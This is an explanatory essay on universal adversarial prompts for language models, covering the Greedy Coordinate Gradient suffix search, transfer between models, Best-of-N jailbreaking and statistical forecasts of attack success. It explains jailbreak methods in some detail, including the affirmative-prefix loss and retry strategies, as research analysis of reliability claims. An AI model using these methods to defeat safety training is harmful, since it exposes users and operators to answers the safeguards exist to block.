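# Universal adversarial prompts, their transfer between models, and what they mean for reliability claims

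## Random inputs, chosen inputs and the probability of failure

A universal adversarial prompt is a short piece of text that makes a language model fail on many different requests when added to them. The text often looks like gibberish that ordinary users would almost never type, but an automated search can find it with little compute, and it sometimes works on models it wasn't built for. The subject began in computer vision, where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly visible changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. Ten years later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described a comparable attack on chatbots. An automated search produced strings that, when placed after a request the chatbot would normally refuse, got it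 to answer.

A company can truthfully report that its model almost never misbehaves in ordinary use, even if someone with a search program can make the same model misbehave repeatedly. The failure rate in ordinary use doesn't measure how easily someone can find inputs that cause failures.

### Tokens, prompts and refusals

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put one token at roughly three-quarters of an English word in many tokenization schemes. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A chatbot writes its answer by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. The prompt is the text that a user submits. The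 model receives it with other text before and after it, such as the operator's standing instructions and markers that show whose turn it is, and the user controls only the prompt.

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to produce good answers, and this stage usually includes safety training, which teaches it to avoid certain kinds of answer. The model learns to refuse instead, typically with an apology followed by a statement that it can't help. Safety training makes such an opening very probable after certain requests, but the model can still open in other ways.

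An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that someone adds after a request and chooses so that the model fails. Suppose developers train a cooking assistant to decline questions about chess. A suffix that gets it to explain how the knight moves is adversarial. If the same suffix also gets it to discuss openings, endgames and famous matches, the suffix is universal, meaning that it works on many requests to the same model. A suffix transfers if it works on a model it wasn't optimised against. The attacker finds the suffix on a source model and then tries it on a target model, such as a rival company's cooking assistant. Transfer matters most when the attacker has white-box access to the source, meaning its weights and gradients, but only black-box access to the target, meaning its inputs and outputs.

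### Failure has a probability only relative to a source of inputs

A system's input distribution is the probability of each possible input reaching it. For ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort a large random sample of messages, and found that nearly 80 percent of use fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Computer programming made up 4.2 percent. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the system does what it should not. The natural probability of failure is the chance that an input drawn from ordinary use falls in that region.

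Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the probability of failure as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where M is the model, x is an input drawn from a distribution D, and C is a check that returns 1 when the output is of the unwanted kind. Without D, there is a set of inputs on which the model fails, but no probability of failure. The same model can have a tiny probability of failure under one distribution and a large one under another.

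Chatbots normally choose their tokens partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by having their models always output the most probable token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. If a prompt counts as failing when this probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the failure region is definite again.

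Natural probability measures how often a random input fails, but not how hard it is to find an input that fails. Szegedy and colleagues' results on small networks that read handwritten digits show the difference. One network made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1). When they computed a change for each picture separately, with an average size of only 0.058, the same network got every picture wrong. In another comparison, accuracy was still 51 percent under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits and that optimisation finds easily. They also saw early signs of transfer. Pictures altered to fool one classifier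 fooled others between 2 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

Even if the probability of failure on random inputs is zero, failures can be easy to find. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and errs only on the rational numbers, which are fractions of two whole numbers. A real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so random tests never find an error. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number, and rounding any test number to three decimals produces one within a second. Nobody thinks that neural networks fail on the rationals in particular, and the same paper raises the question of how training would produce such pockets of error.

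### Counting suffixes

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^20, or about 10^90, different suffixes of 20 tokens. The exact vocabulary size hardly matters for the argument, since with the 48,262 tokens of Wu and Hilton's small models the count is nearer 10^94.

Suppose that only one suffix in 10^30 makes the model fail. This figure is invented, since nobody can count the working suffixes of a real model, but it is meant to be generous to the defender. Someone drawing a trillion suffixes a second uniformly at random would need about 32 billion years on average to find one, more than twice the age of the universe. By any everyday standard such a model never fails, yet 10^60 of the 10^90 possible suffixes would make it fail.

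So a failure region can contain an immense number of inputs and still be a vanishing fraction of the space. Even an infinite set can have a tiny probability. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) illustrates this with whole numbers whose probability halves at each step. If the number 1 has a probability of one half, the number 2 a quarter, and so on, then the infinitely many numbers from 21 upwards have a combined probability of about one in a million.

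### Perplexity, and the probability of one string

Uniform sampling gives each of the 10^90 suffixes the same chance of being drawn, and nearly all of them are noise. This differs from ordinary use, where people type words, mostly in a sensible order. Researchers commonly use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, to gauge how far a string is from what people type.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) sets out the calculation in order to detect break-ins from computer logs. It starts with the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. The average of their negative logarithms is the cross-entropy, and its exponential is the perplexity. A text of T tokens with perplexity P therefore has probability P^(−T). A perplexity of 1,000 means the text is as hard to predict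 as one in which each token is drawn from 1,000 equally likely options. A 20-token suffix with that perplexity has probability 1,000^(−20), or 10^(−60).

The low probability of this suffix doesn't show that a model which fails on it will never fail in practice, because sensible sentences are improbable too. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives perplexities under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for the same sentence with one letter doubled by mistake. A 20-token text as predictable as the correct sentence would have a probability of about 10^(−43). No one should expect to see that exact text, but people send equally improbable texts all day long. Nearly every long prompt that arrives had a negligible probability of being sent.

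Reliability depends on the probability of the whole region, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it. For the 10^60 working suffixes, we can use the language model's probabilities to stand in for ordinary use. If each suffix had a perplexity of 1,000, and so a probability of 10^(−60), the sum would be 1 and every user would be typing one of them. Since they aren't, the typical working suffix must be much less probable. At a perplexity of about 5,600, each suffix has probability 10^(−75) and the region has probability 10^(−15). At 32,000, the perplexity under a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, each has probability 10^(−90) and the region has probability 10^(−30). In both cases the region is 10^60 times as probable as any one of its members, so quoting the probability of a single string as the probability of failure understates it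 by that factor.

The stand-in is rough because ordinary use contains plenty of strange text, such as typing errors, pasted code, tables and half-sentences in another language. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. The filter caught nearly all the prompts with 20-token suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search, which confirms that those suffixes are far from normal prose. But it also rejected 6 to 9 percent of ordinary instructions, depending on the version of the filter, so a prompt with high perplexity is not necessarily an attack.

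The probability of failure in ordinary use can be much higher or lower than the fraction of possible suffixes that work. Suppose one suffix in 10^30 works. If the working suffixes include a common polite phrase, failures could occur in one of every thousand conversations. If they are all gibberish, the probability of failure could be far below 10^(−30).

### What ordinary use can reveal

If prompts arrive independently and each has the same probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n × p when n × p is small. Jones and colleagues use a more general form, in which each prompt has its own probability. They point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans alone in June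 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users, so a billion prompts a day is a modest assumption for a large service.

| Natural probability of failure | Chance that 1,000 test prompts show one | Expected failures at a billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 63 percent | a million a day |
| 10^(−6) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 10^(−9) | 1 in a million | one a day |
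| 10^(−12) | 1 in a billion | one in 2.7 years |
| 10^(−15) | 1 in a trillion | one in about 2,700 years |

The middle rows illustrate a familiar worry about scale. Testers will almost certainly miss a fault that then appears daily in public use, because deployment involves far more inputs than any laboratory test. But at the bottom row's natural probability of 10^(−15), the service could run for a human lifetime and most likely record no failure.

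Its operators would then have a perfect record but know very little about the inputs that cause failures. As Wu and Hilton note, when the true probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs nearly always contains zero failures, so it does not distinguish 10^(−10) from 10^(−20). A year at a billion prompts a day gives an n of less than 10^12. Such a record without failures would put an upper bound on the natural probability of failure, but it would not limit the number of failing inputs or show how long a determined person would need to find one.

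The record also depends on the input distribution staying the same. An attacker chooses prompts instead of drawing them from ordinary use, and anyone who finds a working suffix can post it for others to copy. If one prompt in a million then contains the suffix, and the suffix works reliably, the service fails 1,000 times a day. The probability of failure has risen from 10^(−15) to 10^(−6), although the model and its failure region have not changed.

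All this assumes that somebody can find a suffix. In the worked example, uniform sampling needs about 10^30 attempts. Jain and colleagues put the budget of the search that Zou and colleagues ran on real models at 513,000 model evaluations. The fraction of one in 10^30 was only an assumption, but random sampling would look hopeless even if the fraction were far larger. Each random attempt shows only whether that suffix worked, and the answer is nearly always no. A successful search must get more information than that from each evaluation.

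## Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search for one suffix that works on many requests

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it by swapping one token at a time. It computes how close each suffix comes to making the model fail and uses the model's weights to estimate which swap would get closer, so it needs white-box access. Most of its parts come from earlier work on much simpler systems, such as programs that classify news articles or film reviews.

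### The loss

A search that improves a suffix gradually needs a number to lower, and whether the model refused is only a yes-or-no result. Zou and colleagues therefore gave the search a narrower goal: make the model open its answer with a chosen phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. If a user asks the cooking assistant that declines chess questions how the knight moves, the phrase could be "Sure, here is how the knight moves". A model that has written those words will probably go on to explain the move, because it chooses each new token based on the tokens before it.

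The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model opens with exactly this phrase. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and the phrase consists of the tokens t1 to tH, then

L(x) = −log p(t1 | x) − log p(t2 | x, t1) − … − log p(tH | x, t1, …, tH−1).

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8, one in a thousand gives 6.9, and one half gives 0.7. Computing the loss takes a single run of the model, which returns the probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase at once, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

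Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. One was a complete answer, but a request has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign a higher probability to a different one. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to a single request. The other was the first word alone, but a suffix with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke also makes "Sure" a likely first word. They included the request in the target phrase to prevent this, though it didn't always work in later tests on other models.

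### One step of the search

With 20 tokens in the suffix and 32,000 in the vocabulary, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Finding the best one by running the model on each would take about 640,000 evaluations per step. GCG evaluates only 512, which it chooses with the help of the gradient.

A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when one number in the input changes slightly. A token can't be changed slightly, so each one is written as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The model's first layer turns this list into a shorter one, the token's embedding, and everything after that is smooth arithmetic. This makes it possible to calculate how the loss would change if the 1 shrank a little and one of the zeros grew a little, even though no real text corresponds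 to such a mixture.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used these slopes to change single letters in news articles so that a classifier would mislabel their topic. The estimated change in the loss from a swap is the slope for the new letter minus the slope for the current one. One forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, are enough to score every possible swap at every position. In one example, changing a single letter moved a story about the hundredth birthday of a South African township from world news to science and technology, and the classifier was 95 percent confident in the wrong label. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

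The estimate is crude because the gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. For example, putting "castle" in the seventh position might have an estimated effect of lowering the loss by 1.5. When the search runs the model on the new suffix, the loss may fall by only 0.2, or even rise.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dealt with this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of swaps. They then ran the model on each one and kept the swap that performed best. Their goal was not to make models fail but to find strings that would get a model to do a task it had no special training for, such as judging film reviews by filling in a blank. With the string their search found, a jumble of unrelated words, the model RoBERTa judged 91 percent of reviews correctly, against 85 percent with a prompt they had written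 by hand. A search can evidently use a model's sensitivity to strange text to improve its performance as well as to ruin it.

GCG combines these ideas. In the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, and for each of the 20 positions list the 256 tokens whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 swaps out of about 640,000.
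2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, across all positions.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and start the next step from it.

The search is greedy because it takes the best swap at each step without considering later swaps, and coordinate-based because it changes one position at a time. The published version adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if the old suffix had a lower loss, so the loss can rise at some steps.

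The only important difference from AutoPrompt is in the second step. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and evaluates swaps only there, even if none of them helps much. GCG evaluates the same number of swaps but spreads them over the whole suffix.

### Partial credit

An attack either succeeds or fails, but a suffix that fails can still lower the loss. Zou and colleagues' comparison of search methods illustrates this. They chose 100 strings and searched separately for an input that would make a chatbot output each one exactly. The chatbots were Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models with about seven billion weights each. The comparison included GBDA and PEZ, older methods that make small adjustments in a continuous space and convert the result into real tokens.

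| Search method | Loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches, Vicuna-7B | Loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| PEZ | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |
| GCG | 0.1 | 88% | 0.3 | 57% |

Neither GBDA nor PEZ produced an exact match, but PEZ reached a lower loss on both models. A search can use such differences in loss to guide every step, long before it finds a suffix that works.

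An invented example illustrates how much this helps. Suppose the assistant opens with the target phrase once in 10^12 tries with the starting suffix, a loss of 27.6, and each step lowers the loss by 0.1. After 200 steps the probability has grown almost 500 million times, to about one in 2,000. Someone who looked only at the assistant's answers would almost certainly have seen 200 refusals and concluded that the search was failing, but after 70 more steps the probability is above one half.

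There are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, as many as the combinations of a lock with 20 dials and 32,000 positions per dial. If each dial clicked at the right position, a burglar would need at most 640,000 trials. Suffix tokens can't be found one at a time like this, because the best token in one position depends on the tokens in the others. A search can also reach a suffix that no single swap improves, although changing several tokens at once would. But as long as the search can usually find a swap that lowers the loss, the amount of computation grows with the number of swaps tried per step and the number of steps, and hardly at all with the number of possible suffixes.

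For one request, 500 steps with 512 candidates each require 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. (Jain and colleagues' figure of 513,000 is for 1,000 steps.) If one suffix in 10^30 worked, as in the earlier example, 256,000 random draws would have about a 3 × 10^(−25) probability of finding one.

The search takes a modest amount of computing time. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads, so 256,000 evaluations of a model with seven billion weights, on inputs of 100 tokens, require about 3.6 × 10^17 operations. That takes about an hour on a processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second.

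Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how success grows with the effort an attacker spends. They trained language models of many sizes as classifiers, for instance to recognise spam or to tell good film reviews from bad ones, and ran GCG on each text separately with a suffix of ten tokens. The share of texts on which the attack worked rose smoothly with the computation spent. They describe the trend with the formula

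ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation, and a and b depend on the model and the task. While success is rare, it grows roughly as a power of the computation, so extra effort buys a predictable improvement.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence for partial credit than it looks. Howe and colleagues also tried a baseline that replaced all ten tokens with random ones at every attempt, with no gradient and no memory of earlier attempts, and its success rose with computation too. On these classifiers, suffixes that cause errors are common enough to find by chance, so a successful GCG attack doesn't by itself show that the failure was rare. The comparison between search methods is better evidence for partial credit, because methods that reached a lower loss also succeeded more often.

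### One string for a whole dataset

So far each search has served a single input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for strings that would work on any input from a dataset. They called such a string a trigger and placed it in front of the text. Their search minimises the average loss over the whole dataset,

E[L(y, f(trigger; text))],

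where f is the model, y is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the average runs over the texts. In practice they began with a trigger such as "the the the", took a batch of texts at a time, averaged the gradient over the batch, and used the slopes from HotFlip to pick replacement words. They also kept several promising triggers in play at once, a technique known as beam search.

A one-word trigger cut a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 46 percent, a three-word trigger cut it to 29.1 percent, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13 percent. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express an opinion, so the trigger couldn't work simply by criticizing the film. The search produced a meaningless run of words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project that builds on this method, attributes such nonsense to the search updating each token separately.

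The result was more dramatic on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word to the start of the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 percent on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. These triggers were everyday English words, and the most effective was a negative pronoun.

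The attack worked because certain words in the training data appeared much more often in contradicting sentences than in others, and the models had learned to rely on them. Wallace and colleagues got nearly the same effect without any search. They counted which words went most often with contradictions and put three of them, one at a time, in front of sentences. One model's accuracy fell below 4 percent each time. A string can thus be universal because the model has learned a shortcut that applies to every input. Ordinary inputs can cause this kind of failure too, since people often use negative pronouns.

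Word counts explained less about the third task, reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. The trigger contained an answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. One trigger made the model answer "New York" to 46.7 percent of all "where" questions, whatever the passage was about. When they replaced only "New York" in the trigger with "Los Angeles", the rate rose to 49.2 percent. When they shortened every question to the single word "where?", the attack always worked. The model largely picked a phrase that resembled the answer to a "where" question and made little use of the rest. Triggers made from words that often appear next to answers did only slightly better than inserting the answer by itself, so the search had found something that word counts had missed.

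Wallace and colleagues also restarted the search several times. Each run reached a similar loss, so they concluded that many effective triggers exist.

### Ordinary tasks on newer models

Wallace and colleagues fooled small, single-purpose networks on these tasks. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, ran a similar experiment on three small general-purpose language models. They looked for a single suffix of 4, 6 or 10 tokens that would lower accuracy on five different tasks at once. Their search gives each position a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, rather than swapping tokens. It adjusts those probabilities gradually and takes the most probable token in each position at the end. The search aims to make the correct answer less probable, after correcting for how probable the model rates that answer before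 it has read a question. They also banned the answer words from the suffix, so that it couldn't just state the wrong answer.

For Qwen2-1.5B, the model on which they ran the search, the results without worked examples in the prompt were as follows.

| Task | Accuracy without suffix | Change with 4 tokens | Change with 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two sentences paraphrases? | 77% | −28 points | −24 points |
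| Is this film review positive? | 91% | −17 points | −12 points |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74% | −16 points | −11 points |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 64% | −6 points | −5 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 83% | −6 points | −2 points |

The model could only guess on paraphrases. The ten-token suffix did less damage than the four-token one on every task, even though ten tokens allow far more combinations. The search probably missed the best ten-token suffixes, because a suffix that long could always have contained the shorter one or something close to it.

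Soor and colleagues also ran older methods, including AutoPrompt and the one from Wallace and colleagues, on the same tasks. The four-token strings from these methods changed accuracy by at most three points in this setting. They were just as strange, so the 28-point drop can't be explained just by odd text before the answer confusing so small a model.

Soor and colleagues write that worked examples in the prompt partly protect a model, but their results for Qwen2-1.5B don't support this. The four-token suffix did more damage on all five tasks when the prompt included four examples. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy by 30 points with the examples and 17 without them. The protection appears mainly on the other two models, for which they had not optimised the suffix.

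These tasks are unrelated to safety training, and their right answers are known in advance, so failures are unambiguous. One suffix can mislead a model across many inputs, even on tasks where it hasn't been trained to refuse.

### Twenty-five requests at once

For chatbots, Zou and colleagues turned GCG into a universal search by adding up the losses of several requests. Each request has its own target phrase, such as "Sure, here is how the knight moves" or "Sure, here is a history of the chess clock", but all share one suffix. At each step, the search uses the summed gradients to make the shortlist and the summed exact losses to choose among the 512 candidates. Suppose that a swap lowers the loss by 0.8 on the first request and by 0.1 on the second, but raises it by 0.3 on the third. The total falls by 0.6, so the swap counts as an improvement even though it makes the third request harder.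 Before adding the gradients, the search limits each to the same maximum length so that one request with a very large gradient doesn't determine the shortlist alone.

The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for the whole set from the start. It also takes fewer evaluations. Over 500 steps, the search needs at most 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million evaluations, the number it would take if all 25 requests were active throughout. That many would take about a day on the processor in the earlier estimate. In that time, the search can try at most 6.4 million of the 10^90 possible suffixes, or fewer than one in 10^83.

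In 2023, Zou and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to optimise one suffix on 25 requests that the chatbots were supposed to refuse, then tested it on 100 others. The suffix worked almost as well on the new requests as on the original 25, with success rates of 98 versus 100 percent for Vicuna-7B and 84 versus 88 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, even if the answer was wrong, and a person had to judge some cases.

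With the same loss, requests (25) and number of evaluations, AutoPrompt also reached a 98 percent success rate on Vicuna-7B, but only 35 percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna-7B was evidently so easy to attack that the choice of method hardly mattered. On the more resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat, letting the search consider every position more than doubled the success rate. Testing that model with AutoPrompt alone would therefore have made it seem far safer than it was.

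On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the universal suffix worked better than suffixes tailored to single requests. It succeeded on 84 percent of requests, compared with 56 percent when Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests. This may be partly because the universal search could use up to 25 times as many evaluations. It may also matter that a suffix for one request can lower the loss by exploiting a peculiarity of its target phrase, without making the model more likely to answer, whereas a suffix for 25 requests has to help with all of them. Some of the suffixes contained readable fragments that amounted to an instruction to repeat the request after the word "Sure". The search found these fragments itself because they lowered the loss.

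### Models of 2025 and 2026

The same search does much worse on several later models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against three open models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. The attack succeeded on 62.6 percent of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9 percent to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0 percent to GPT-OSS-20B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack.

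However, they allowed only 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a twelfth of what Zou and colleagues used on one request. The three models also come from different developers and differ in much more than size. When Howe and colleagues compared models of the same family, size did not reliably predict how easy a model was to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest, with 12 billion weights, less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

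Training against the attack had a clearer effect in their experiments. Repeatedly attacking the classifiers and training them on the results cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds. The rate rose again when the attacker used more computation. For a model of fixed size, doubling the computation on both sides favored the attacker, though the advantage shrank as models grew.

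The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Earlier studies often counted every answer without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success. By that rule, Tan and colleagues' success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B would have been 93.3 percent, but with GPT-4o as the judge it was 62.6 percent. For nearly a third of the requests, the answer contained no such phrase but still wasn't what the attacker wanted.

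*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated the universal search with 25 requests on newer models and scored how harmful the answers were. The average scores were only 0.049 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.026 on Qwen2.5-32B. The suffix got the models to comply, but they answered with unrelated content, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. This is much the same failure as the joke that Zou and colleagues had tried to exclude. The loss rewards an opening phrase, and these models produced the phrase without going on to give the requested answer.

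The attack partly worked on Llama-3.1-8B, with an average score of 0.286 on the 25 requests used in the search and 0.281 on new ones. Even a weak suffix therefore had about the same effect on requests that weren't used to find it. Both figures are averages of graded scores, so they can't be compared directly with the 2023 success rates.

A better algorithm or a larger search budget could raise these success rates. The 4 percent that Tan and colleagues measured on GPT-OSS-20B, for example, is the result of one algorithm from 2023 with 20,000 evaluations per attempt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 35 percent to 84 percent, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since designed search algorithms of this type that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

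## Repeated random changes to a prompt

Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs the model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their strongest chatbots. An outsider sees only the answers, and a refusal gives little hint of how close the prompt came to working, so the attacker makes small random changes and tries again until one attempt succeeds. Unlike uniform sampling, which would need 32 billion years to find one suffix in 10^30, this method starts from a request that the attacker has chosen. In 2024, at most 10,000 tries per request were enough to make several leading chatbots fail on half or more of the requests in a standard test.

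### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A program makes random surface changes that leave the request readable, sends it to the model and has a judge check the answer. It repeats this with fresh changes until the model answers the request or the program has made N attempts. The program doesn't use earlier refusals to choose later changes.

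The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that chatbots should refuse, and allowed up to 10,000 tries for each. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then reviewed every answer it flagged. An attack on a request counted as successful if at least one answer contained relevant information, even if that information was incomplete.

When asked once in the original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 0.6 percent of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on none. With 10,000 tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 78 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 percent and GPT-4o on 89 percent. With only a hundred tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 41 percent and GPT-4o on 50 percent. The hundred tries on GPT-4o cost nine dollars.

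Both the changes to the prompt and the model's choice of tokens are partly random in this procedure. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent the original requests 500 times unchanged. On three leading models, varying the request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating it. They also ran the full attack with the models set to choose the most probable token at each step, which removes nearly all the randomness from the answers. The success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the prompt was therefore enough by itself to produce most of the successful attacks.

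However, the prompts this method finds are often unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts another 100 times under normal settings, the models failed again only about 30 percent of the time on average. In Jones and colleagues' terms, these prompts have a modest elicitation probability. If the failure region includes only prompts that make a model fail more than half the time, it excludes many of these prompts, even though each has caused a failure at least once.

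The changes that worked showed no significant relation to the content of the request. But requests that took many tries on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models.

### From single tries to a power law

If each try on a given request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for failures among ordinary prompts. If a model refuses a request 99 percent of the time (p = 0.01), someone using a program to repeat the request with random changes has a 63 percent chance of getting an answer within 100 tries and a 99 percent chance within 500.

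The rates that Hughes and colleagues measured over all 159 requests rose much more slowly than this. They fitted them with the formula

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the unbroken share, meaning the share of requests on which no try has yet succeeded. (At a success rate of 95 percent, for example, it is 0.051.) The formula then means that ten times as many tries always divide the unbroken share by the same number, 10^b. This is a power law. The constant b was similar for many of the models while a differed widely, so the models started from different levels but extra tries helped about equally.

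A single request's chance of remaining unbroken after N tries is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. The power law across many requests arises because p varies between them. Suppose the cooking assistant declines questions about chess, but half of those questions succeed once in 10 tries on average, a quarter once in 100, an eighth once in 1,000, and so on. The average chance per try is about 0.053. The table compares this mixture with an assistant for which every question has that average chance.

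| Tries per question | Unbroken share, same chance for all | Unbroken share, mixed chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 8% |

When the chance p that a single try succeeds varies across questions in this way, the share of questions still unbroken halves each time the number of tries N grows tenfold, which is a power law with b = 0.3. The chance that any one question stays unbroken still falls exponentially once N is large compared with its 1/p, but there are always harder questions left.

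Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation against the Best-of-N data. Each of the 159 requests followed the exponential formula, while their average followed a power law for most models. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). This is because (1 − p)^N, the chance that a request is still unbroken after N tries, is close to 1 if p is much smaller than 1/N and close to 0 if p is much larger. The unbroken requests are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/N, and with that density their share is proportional to N^(−b).

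One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't fit the power law, and its success rate rose faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to it succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the average down.

### Forecasting many tries from few

Testing a model with 10,000 tries on every request takes a lot of compute, so a developer may want to predict the result from 100. The obvious method, using each request's share of successes in the first 100 tries as its p in the formula, can underestimate how many requests will break, because a request with no successes gets p = 0 and is predicted never to break. If its true p is one in 300, it has a 72 percent chance of no success in 100 tries but a 96 percent chance of at least one in 1,000.

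Feng, Liu and colleagues avoid this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) by estimating how p is distributed across all the requests. They assume a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). α and β determine its shape, and when α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. They count the successes on each request and choose the α and β that make these counts most probable. A request with no successes then suggests that its p is small but not necessarily zero.

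For large N, the model gives

success rate ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is the power law again, with α in the role of b. In practice they usually start from the unbroken share observed after n tries and multiply it by (n/N)^α. If 40 percent of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast is 20 percent after 1,000 tries and 10 percent after 10,000. The attacker would need about 100,000 tries per request to bring the unbroken share down to 5 percent.

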